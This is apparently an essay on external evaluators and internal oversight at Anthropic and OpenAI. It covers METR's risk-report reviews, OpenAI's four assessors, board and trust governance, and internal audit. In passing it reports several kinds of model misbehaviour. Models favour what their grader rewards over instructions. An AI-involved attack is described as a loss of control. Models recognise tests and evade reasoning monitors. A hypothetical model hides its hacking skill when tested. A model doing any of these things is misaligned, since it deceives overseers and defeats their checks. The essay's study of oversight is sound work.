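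The objection to how Anthropic chooses its evaluators is harder to answer. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that companies' control over access gives them leverage over what evaluators report, and that evaluators know this even if nobody says it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports in general terms that some critics compare private AI auditors to accounting firms with conflicts of interest and conclude that only state regulation will be enough.

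METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but at least one other evaluator is less clearly separate from Anthropic's business. In September the company named Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, to do work including adversarial testing and checking whether models behave as intended. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least a billion dollars to developing new safeguards. Faculty's staff may be scrupulous, but its parent company has a large commercial interest in the relationship with Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own requirement that evaluators have no financial dependence on it.

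The best reply in METR's case is its record. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of problems with the sample size, the framing and the detail of the questions. Over the following months, Anthropic gave METR more access. This is evidence that METR can criticise Anthropic and keep working there, though it is only one company's behaviour towards one evaluator. It also doesn't show how Anthropic would react if METR reported that a model was too dangerous to keep using.

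### METR's reviews of the August risk report

Anthropic published its second risk report, a 186-page document covering February to July, on 14 August. The company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its models had come close to the maximum score on its best task-based tests.

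METR reviewed these two sections under quite different conditions, neither of which was the new employee-level arrangement.

In the misalignment section, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is very unlikely. It also argues that safeguards would probably limit the damage from several of the remaining kinds of misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. They used only Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight.

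thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sums up the verdict as doubts about the methodology combined with agreement that the risk is low. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, it made no redactions, and its comments led to minor changes but did not alter any conclusion. The larger weakness is that the reviewers worked from one document written by the company. They could find gaps in its reasoning, but they could hardly discover a fact that Anthropic had left out or got wrong.

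METR had much more information for the section on automated research, drawing on the private version of the risk report and extensive non-public data from its 11-week study. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but said it was plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that, on her reading of the evidence and Anthropic's safety policy, the company seemed to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

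METR published the study the same day. It estimated that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on an index that combines benchmark scores. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause. Staff using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That figure came from informal polls and interviews, and the measured acceleration was much smaller, which is a good reason not to take the figure literally.

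METR also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further. This may be the most important finding for forecasting the next year, but readers can't examine the argument because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

The terms of this study allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information. According to METR's report, which uncutnews.ch reproduced in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had removed much of the most informative evidence behind them. METR supplied a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It warned that the public would have to rely on METR's judgment far more than was ideal, especially because much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

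Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted part of this criticism. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote "We redacted a lot" and acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could also show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that concerned METR. The safety argument is plausible, but it is also convenient for a company preparing to sell shares to the public, and outsiders who can't see the evidence can't tell how much of it would help a competitor.

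McCandlish described this study as separate from the embedded-evaluator commitment, so its redactions don't show that Anthropic has broken its October promise. But evidence about what is speeding up research doesn't obviously count as customer data, legally privileged material or architecture. If those are the only grounds for redaction, Anthropic will have to let METR's embedded team publish the kind of evidence the company removed in November.

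## OpenAI's four assessors and its largest reinforcement learning run

On 12 September, the day Amodei made his proposal, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. He promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In a post that thezvi quotes, Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who has since left OpenAI, took the promise to mean continued access as well. On that reading, OpenAI could break the pledge by giving evaluators too little access or by giving it for too short a time.

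The term "employee-like" is vague, since OpenAI's employees presumably don't all have the same access. The most sensible reading is the access of a staff member who does similar work, which is roughly what Anthropic gave METR.

Ten days later OpenAI published a more detailed document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wanted assessors to examine its safety cases for training, evaluation, internal deployment and release. They would check whether the evidence is sound, whether staff followed a safety case's conditions, and whether training rewards deception or getting round restrictions. Other assessors would attack the safeguards. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* also lists dangerous capabilities and investigations of critical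 misalignment incidents as areas for assessment.

The same document made access "proportionate", within legal, security and intellectual property limits. Employee-like access would let an assessor follow a hunch into a system that nobody had thought relevant. With proportionate access, the assessor starts from an agreed question and receives what OpenAI accepts is needed to answer it. The agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November provide proportionate access.

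### Four assessments on different terms

OpenAI said in November that assessors would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation. The first assessments cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so the programme includes unreleased models. The terms differ a good deal between the four organisations.

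| Assessor | Question | Duration | Access | Contact with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Four months | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | Employees whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports, subject to redaction of confidential information |
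| METR | How did models misbehave in the largest RL run, and what did OpenAI miss? | Not stated by OpenAI | Checkpoints, records of attempts and monitoring records from that run | Not stated by OpenAI | No specific terms stated by OpenAI |
| Transluce | How good and how complete are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Its own report, subject to redaction, with no results on internal-only models |
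| Goodfire | What is going on inside models as they train? | Not stated by OpenAI | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Findings as the work goes on |

Apollo has the broadest assignment. Its team of six will test four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert human control, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The last claim supports the others, because finding no subversion in testing or internal use is much weaker evidence if a model can hide its planning.

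Apollo Research's earlier work with OpenAI gives some reason to doubt the claim about training. Apollo says it found that, as RL progresses, models can increasingly favour what their grader rewards over what users ask for, or over what OpenAI's leadership says it wants. A model that learns to do what its grader rewards has learned something other than to follow instructions, though this doesn't show that it resists control. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims, and each will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess.

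Transluce will check the tests that OpenAI runs on models after pre-training. It takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the work, and it will report publicly what it requested and what OpenAI refused. This is useful because readers will see the specific gaps in the evidence instead of a general warning that access was limited.

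Transluce's agreement also contains the clearest carve-out for unreleased models in the programme. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model, including its raw chains of thought, but can't publish results related to such models. If OpenAI's tests caught deception in a released model but missed it in a stronger internal one, the public report could include only the first result. Transluce will send a complete, unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside management will read the unpublished results. Transluce's announcement does not say whether it may publish those results once OpenAI releases the model. Unless it may, the public could go on using a model without knowing that an assessor had found a gap in OpenAI's testing.

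Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model. It will use its own software to monitor training runs, track down unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) calls Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

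Interpretability work during training could be very valuable, because a researcher who finds the cause of a model's bad behavior mid-run can do more about it than one who finds the behavior months later. But if Goodfire helps OpenAI repair a run and then reports on how that run went, it is partly assessing its own work. I would count Goodfire's work more as extra safety research, with publication as a bonus, than as oversight.

 

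### METR and the largest run

OpenAI has asked METR to assess misaligned behaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can sample relevant checkpoints, the run's misalignment monitoring records, and training and evaluation rollouts (records of the model's attempts at tasks). Within those limits, METR sets its own priorities and can revise its searches and experiments as it learns more.

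These kinds of evidence are much more useful together than separately. METR could search the rollouts for agents that cheated, then check the monitoring records to see whether OpenAI had caught them. It could use the checkpoints to find out roughly when the cheating began. It could also run elicitation experiments, which place a model in situations designed to bring out a behaviour, to see whether the model also cheats outside the tasks where it learned to.

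This access is broader than what METR and Redwood Research had in the Hugging Face investigation, where they could not investigate how the behaviour arose in training and did not have access to the main model. It may also exceed METR's access at Anthropic in one respect, because the reported terms there don't promise checkpoints.

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreement's scope is "less expansive" than METR's alignment assessment proposal, published in October. The biggest difference is that the agreement covers one run, at least in its first phase, while OpenAI describes the proposal as a broad survey of misalignment. Mother Jones describes the proposal's aim as understanding the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's agents.

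METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, and gave the Hugging Face attack as its example. Under the agreement, it gets the monitoring records of the selected run, which will include an incident only if it happened during that run and OpenAI recorded it. This limit matters because the Hugging Face attack may be one of many serious cases. In a lawsuit filed against OpenAI the same week, California's attorney general called the attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", ITPro reports. A survey of incidents could help to settle that allegation.

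METR wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have, including the training code and the company's simulation tools. OpenAI says that assessors in general may receive source code, but does not include it in what it promises METR. Without the code, METR may be able to see that a model learned to cheat but struggle to tell which part of the set-up rewarded the cheating.

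The agreement comes closest to the proposal in letting METR decide what to look for in the run, although OpenAI chose the run.

This run is a good place to start because a large RL run puts strong pressure on a model to find whatever scores well, which makes it a likely place for bad habits to form. One run may also produce more rollouts than a small team could read, and METR might learn more from studying it closely than from skimming ten. An exemption for the most capable systems would remove this run from outside view, whereas OpenAI has opened it to outside assessors.

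However, the largest run isn't necessarily the most capable or the most dangerous. A smaller run that starts from a better model can produce a stronger result. The model behind most of the July attack was a research model that OpenAI never intended for production, and METR's assignment wouldn't cover such a model unless it came out of the selected run. METR also can't easily tell what caused a behaviour from a single run. For example, a similar run without a change in the scoring would help METR find out whether that change made agents more deceptive.

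OpenAI and METR have only a preliminary agreement for a second METR assessment, which would examine OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI intends it to be broader than METR's recent monitoring test, but the two organizations haven't settled its scope. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* has separate guides to assessing whether a developer's agents could get away with serious harm and how much AI is speeding up the developer's research. The monitoring assessment could answer part of the question about harm. None of the four assignments covers the speed of research, the subject of the most striking findings from METR's study at Anthropic.

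### What employees can tell Apollo

OpenAI decides which of its employees can talk freely to Apollo's team. If any other employee approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list.

Apollo then faces the restriction on publishing what it hears. Suppose an approved engineer mentions that, for two weeks, the scoring in one training environment rewarded agents for switching off a logging tool. This would be strong evidence against the claim that training gave models no incentive to subvert control. Apollo would first look for the episodes in the training data. If it found them, it would have confirmed the point independently and could publish it, subject to the ordinary redactions.

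If the episodes lay outside the data that Apollo could see, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to formally attest that the engineer was right. Apollo could publish the engineer's information only with that attestation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could tell readers so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

The rule has a reasonable purpose. Employees misremember things and speculate about work that isn't theirs, and an assessor shouldn't publish a remark made over lunch as a finding. A formal statement from OpenAI is also better evidence, because the company would have to answer for it if it were false.

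But the rule works best for facts that leave a trace in the data, which Apollo could have found anyway. It works badly for things that only people know, such as a manager telling a team to skip a test, or researchers distrusting the result of their own experiment. Internal messages might confirm some of these, but Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors has access to OpenAI's Slack. She added that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees.

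A refusal to attest is also hard to interpret. OpenAI might decline because the engineer was wrong or because the information is commercially sensitive or embarrassing, and Apollo's report would contain the same sentence in each case. A reader could learn more from several refusals on one subject than from a single one.

When Apollo asks for an attestation, it also reveals to OpenAI what somebody has told it. If only a few approved people knew the fact, OpenAI may be able to guess that the engineer was the source. An employee who foresees this may keep quiet. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its staff to talk to METR's team as they would to a colleague.

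### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI employees had a recent reason to be careful. Shortly before the announcement, the company fired three safety researchers, Balesni, Korbak and Wang, who had been closely involved with the outside report on the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, they were ostensibly fired for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety.

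All three have criticised the November terms, arguing that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants and that Altman's commitment has shrunk. Balesni wrote that, in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access and scope. Given what Altman had promised in public, he asked his colleagues "Why are we having these conversations at all?", and nobody had a good answer.

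OpenAI disputes the researchers' account. It remains unverified what they shared, with whom, and whether they had reason to think they were allowed to. thezvi leaves open whether the dismissals were justified. The three may judge OpenAI harshly because they had just lost their jobs, but they also knew more than most people about how it deals with outside investigators. Their criticism of the terms doesn't depend on who is right about the dismissals, because anyone can compare the published terms with the pledge.

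Even if OpenAI had good grounds, other employees who are unsure what counts as helping an assessor and what counts as leaking will probably tell assessors less than they are allowed to. OpenAI could reduce this effect by telling staff in writing what they may say to assessors and promising not to punish them for saying it.

### Whether OpenAI weakened the pledge

Transluce, one of the assessors, says its own access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. This is the best evidence that the agreements fall short of that standard, since Transluce has little reason to undersell its own project. The periods are also short, and six weeks or four months is not continued access unless further assessments follow.

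Critics disagree somewhat about how bad this is. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, argues that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI have the final say over much of what the assessors investigate or set different terms for each of them. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who works on AI policy, called METR's assignment extremely narrow but thought the four collaborations were a reasonable first step. thezvi takes a similar view and is glad the work is happening, since nobody forced OpenAI to do it. He also notes that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord, September's voluntary agreement, and did not mention Altman's pledge.

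OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said that the company expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. Ahmad defended the access, saying it is deep where it matters most and covers some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use. OpenAI says it designed its protocols, with input from the assessors, to balance deep access against security and confidentiality. The protocols include a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and cooling-off periods.

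The security argument justifies some of the limits better than others. Company devices and checks on reports help protect secrets such as training code. But if OpenAI already uses these measures, vets the assessors and binds them to confidentiality, it gains little extra security by choosing which of its employees they can talk to.

The claim that this is a first phase is easier to test, because Transluce and OpenAI intend to hold a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with more models, deeper access to the tests, and information on how test results affect decisions to release a model. If that happens as described and METR's assignment expands beyond one run, the November agreements will look like a cautious start. So far OpenAI has delivered considerably less than Altman promised, though the publication terms are better than in June, when METR needed OpenAI's approval for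 its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo's agreement allows redaction of confidential information, but not of findings merely because they are unfavourable.

### OpenAI's own rules for stronger models

OpenAI's internal rules get stricter as its models get more capable. In August it introduced requirements for models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the July attack. The requirements apply whether or not OpenAI plans to sell the model.

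OpenAI also paused RL training aimed at deployment for two weeks in August as a precaution, and kept its largest planned frontier RL run on hold until August 28. *Path to Astra* described both measures the following month. METR may now be examining that run, though OpenAI could have completed a larger one since. If it is the same run, METR will be able to look for problems that remained after OpenAI judged it safe to go ahead.

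On 18 November OpenAI described staged reviews for its more capable models. Its latest release shows why the strictest rules now apply to products as well as experiments. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that both new models meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released to meet the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet and tightened internal security against both human misuse and unauthorised behaviour by the models.

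These rules are stricter for the strongest systems instead of exempting them, but OpenAI applies them to itself. OpenAI measures how capable a model is, sets the requirements and decides whether it has met them. The measurements may also be getting less reliable. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test could pass a review it should fail.

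An outside assessor could check whether OpenAI follows its own rules. The September document included a similar role for assessors, which was to verify that teams had kept to the conditions of a safety case. thezvi points out that none of the four November assignments includes such a check. Transluce will see some safety case documents, and METR may find evidence in its one run that a control failed, but neither is assigned to determine whether OpenAI met its August requirements before it resumed training.

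## Reporting lines inside companies

An employee could check whether OpenAI met its own August requirements before it resumed training, and she might be able to see the evidence without the contract an outsider would need. But if she finds that it didn't meet them, and she works for the managers who wanted to resume, they can ignore the finding, cut her team's budget or dismiss her. A direct reporting line lets her bypass those managers and report to people who can overrule them, usually directors.

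OpenAI and Anthropic each have a body above management that could act on such findings. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can block a release. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust mainly chooses directors, so it would have to work through them.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that under a memorandum with California's attorney general, the Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. The memorandum also lets a committee within the Foundation require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

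So the committee can decide that the thresholds themselves are too lax, as well as check whether staff applied them correctly. But its explicit power to halt concerns releases, so it doesn't cover a model that is still in training or that OpenAI uses only internally. The committee might still influence a training run through its authority over safety procedures, for example by requiring OpenAI to monitor every training environment before a run resumes. It is much less clear that it could order OpenAI to abandon the run.

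The committee presumably gets most of its information from management. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards. Sam Altman, or someone designated to act for him, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Transluce's unredacted report will give the committee findings that management hasn't edited, but they will come from only one short project.

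A board usually chooses and replaces its committees' members, so this committee's members probably depend on the Foundation's other directors for their seats. Many of those directors also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law at UCLA, told Stokel-Walker that for people in that position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The Foundation also owns 26% of the company, so a blocked release could cost the nonprofit money even if no director personally gained or lost anything.

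OpenAI has taken some steps against this. The committee's chair, the machine-learning professor Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who became a Foundation director in September 2026, is a nonvoting observer on the commercial board. Aprill thinks the settlement with California is stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mostly handing out grants. But she cautions that outsiders can hardly judge how well OpenAI governs itself when it has to publish so little.

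### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with US regulators beforehand, the company describes its Long-Term Benefit Trust as an independent body of "financially disinterested" trustees. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which pays it nothing but generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The number of directors it could elect was to rise gradually, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

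The trust has places for five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The company's founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' involvement could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader. The other trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. The physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*.

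Most accounts say the trust fills four of the board's seven seats. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, an AI-assisted rewrite of press reports, says the trust fills three seats alone and nominates a seventh director, whom it can't appoint or remove without the consent of the board's nominating committee. Head Topics expects the founders to control that committee. The source is weak for such an important detail, but an exception would be consistent with Anthropic's statement that the trust "generally" has the authority to appoint and remove these directors. The Reuters story in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using an exemption from the stock exchange's rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee.

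One seat determines whether the trust's directors can outvote the rest of the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the LessWrong author loops, described the board as it stood on 7 October, before the share sale. One of the trust's four seats had been empty since a director resigned in May. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, with Dario Amodei, as chief executive, able to break most ties. The trust therefore went about five months without the majority it was entitled to. If the Head Topics version is correct, the founders could bring back the three-to-three split by refusing consent.

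The trust has less direct power over the company's work. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the powers in the prospectus don't allow the trust to dismiss the chief executive. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, reports that the trust can block important decisions, under terms that Anthropic has not disclosed. loops found a narrower provision in the company's charter, which requires Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, presumably so that the trust can try to prevent them through its directors.

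A company's board normally has the authority to overrule management on anything, including a training run. Anthropic's arrangement may therefore cover more than OpenAI's committee does, but only if the directors agree to use that authority. Frazier did not recall the prospectus explicitly requiring management to defer to the board on releasing a dangerous model.

It is also unclear who can overrule the trustees. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) says that shareholders have "little-understood powers" to override the trust. The charter contains no such provision, according to loops, who concluded that it must be in the trust's own agreement, which wasn't public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Another special share gives the seven founders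 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose. If Mowshowitz is right, the trust's independence depends partly on the people it is supposed to check.

| | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses its members | Probably the OpenAI Foundation's board | The trustees, though the founders helped choose the first ones |
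| Who informs it | Presumably management, plus Transluce for one project | Anthropic, which must give notice of certain actions |
| Power over a release | Can halt it | Mainly through the directors it elects |
| Power over a training run | Can require changes to safety procedures, but may be unable to halt the run | Mainly through the directors it elects |
| Who can remove or overrule it | Probably the Foundation's board can replace members | Trustees vote on seats when terms end; founders and employees can reportedly overrule the trust |

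Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair, given who the trustees are and how little of their formal power concerns particular models. A technical finding would more naturally go to the board's safety and risk committee. According to Reuters, the committee's current members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both, according to loops, who inferred this in Liddell's case.

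### The crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's board had considerable formal power before the company restructured. Its directors ran a nonprofit that controlled the business, and they had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. On 17 November 2023 they fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, and several venture capital firms also pressed for Altman's return. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* notes that the staff held valuable equity in the company. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

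The crisis shows that directors can have the legal right to make a decision and still be unable to make it last, because the company is worth little without its staff. It is unclear how far the dispute concerned safety. Fortune describes safety as reportedly part of the reason, but an independent review cited by Stokel-Walker attributed the board's decision to a breakdown in trust. The crisis therefore doesn't show how a board would fare if it tried to stop a dangerous model.

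A board might find it easier to halt a training run than to fire a popular chief executive. Nobody has to lose their job, and a pause of a few weeks probably does little harm to the value of employees' shares. OpenAI's two-week pause in August also gives directors a precedent for ordering one. Test results would probably persuade employees more easily than a general statement about candour. A board would find it much harder to halt a company's best model permanently.

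After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. One difference is that Anthropic's trustees choose directors, who then decide whether to dismiss executives. But a trust that replaced directors in order to remove Dario Amodei would still need the company to keep operating afterward. The founders' voting power would probably make such a conflict harder for the trust, though it also protects the company from outside investors who want faster growth.

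The opposite danger is that nobody can correct an overseer who makes bad decisions. Fortune compares OpenAI's old structure with the independent board that the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's had under its owner, Unilever. Fried, a critic of that arrangement, told Fortune that the board's members could do as they liked, whatever the damage to Unilever, and were hard to remove. Several US states divested almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings. So there are good reasons to have a way to remove overseers, provided management can't use it simply because it dislikes a finding.

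### Internal audit

Neither the committee nor the trust can itself read thousands of training transcripts. In many large companies, boards rely on internal audit, a permanent team that checks whether the company's controls work. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose adapting it to AI. The auditors work within the company, but their head, the chief audit executive, reports to the board, not to the managers whose work they examine. In some companies, the head reports to an audit committee, a smaller group of directors.

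The chief audit executive first assesses the company's main risks and proposes a plan of audits, which the board approves. This gives the auditors some protection before they have found anything, because a research manager can't keep a training run out of the plan without persuading the board. The auditors then examine the evidence and send their conclusions to the board. In principle, they have unrestricted access to the company's information.

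Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of a model, of the systems around it, and of the company's governance. An audit of the model could check whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect how it behaves. This gives the most direct evidence, but it needs scarce experts and goes out of date quickly. It may not be feasible for an unreleased model that changes rapidly. An audit of the surrounding systems covers controls such as logging, monitoring and access, while a governance audit covers who makes decisions and whether anybody can override the rules.

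The last two seem more practical for a training run than they might sound. An auditor who didn't know how to train a frontier model could have found the gap in OpenAI's monitoring before the Hugging Face attack by comparing a list of test environments with a list of the monitors running on each. A governance audit could check whether OpenAI met its August requirements.

The company can employ all the auditors itself, outsource the work, or have an internal head bring in outside specialists. Gomez and colleagues favour the third option because it can give people different levels of access while preserving independence and credibility with outsiders. They also consider letting auditors view sensitive material only in a secure environment or for a limited time. Full outsourcing exposes more secrets, though it may look more independent.

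Internal audit dates back to the 1930s and is standard in listed companies and financial firms. This shows that it can work alongside ordinary business, but it is weak evidence that auditors can stop something profitable, since banks with audit departments have still failed. Bank auditors also have more settled standards to apply than AI auditors, who may have to decide whether a test for deception works before they can judge whether the company passed it.

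Few AI companies had made internal audit part of their published safety plans by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the plans of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven of the twelve got 0% for involving internal audit. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was also 0%, although Anthropic scored 75%. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without detailing it.

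The median score for risk governance as a whole, which includes board oversight, audit and transparency, was 20%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, so existing plans, taken together, already contained much of what Stelling and colleagues wanted. They also found that most plans did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto, and used wording such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, which makes it hard for an auditor to report that a company broke a commitment.

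These scores measure what companies wrote down. A company would score badly if it never mentioned its good audit team, and could score well if it promised a team and then neglected it. The criteria follow a framework proposed by Campos and others, and Campos helped do the scoring, so the percentages depend heavily on one view of good risk management. The zeros for internal audit are easier to interpret than the overall scores, because they mostly mean that the plans contained no commitment to internal audit.

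### One finding, two routes

Suppose a safety researcher is comparing checkpoints from her company's largest RL run, which has three weeks left. She finds that the later checkpoints do worse on tests of hacking skill, but only when the model's written reasoning suggests it has recognised the test. The model may be hiding what it can do. If so, the company could choose safeguards that are too weak.

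In an ordinary reporting line, a researcher who finds signs of possible underperformance in a model tells her manager, who tells the head of research. The head of research is responsible for finishing the run on time. He could pause it, but he might reasonably think the evidence is thin and ask for more experiments, which take three weeks. At OpenAI, the finding might then go to the Safety Advisory Group and on to Altman. Everyone who passes it on can shorten it or make it sound less alarming. By the time the Safety and Security Committee considers the release, the finding may be one sentence saying that researchers investigated possible underperformance and found no conclusive evidence.

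Now suppose the company has a chief audit executive who reports directly to the board. The researcher takes the same result to her. The executive has someone else repeat the comparison on a fresh sample, asks the head of research for his explanation, and sends the new result and the explanation to the board within a week.

At OpenAI, the directors would be those on the Safety and Security Committee. They could demand better tests and warn Altman that they would block the release without them. The finding would arrive before training ended, but the committee's clearest power is over release, so it might not be able to stop the final two weeks of training or keep employees from using the finished model internally.

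At Anthropic, the auditor would go to the board's safety and risk committee, which could take the matter to the whole board. A majority of directors could then tell management to pause the run. If the directors refused, the trustees could try to replace some of them, though this seems unlikely to happen within two weeks. The trust is better suited to correcting a board that keeps ignoring bad news than to settling a dispute about one run.

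### What a direct line can protect

In this example, the auditor's direct line to the directors helps mainly because it bypasses the head of research. Even if he is honest, he has the most to lose from a delay, and people who have spent months on a run tend to find innocent explanations for strange results. The auditor can also report the research head's explanation, so the directors don't hear only the case for stopping.

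The reporting line also creates a record. Once directors have received a written warning, they can't credibly claim that nobody told them, and management has to give a reason for continuing. The record can protect managers too, if they considered the warning carefully and had good grounds to go ahead. An outside evaluator or a court could later compare what the company knew with what it did.

A reporting line does much less to protect the auditor. If management can dismiss her, as OpenAI's management did with three safety researchers this autumn, she may soften a report even if nobody edits it. A direct line would give her real protection only if the directors also controlled her appointment, budget, pay and dismissal.

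Yoshino and Lemos want similar protection for independent bodies that oversee AI companies. They call for funding that the company can't take back, and for fixed, staggered terms with removal only for cause. Anthropic's trustees fall short of this because their terms last only one year. But the trustees elect one another, so the short terms threaten a dissenting trustee more than the trust as a whole.

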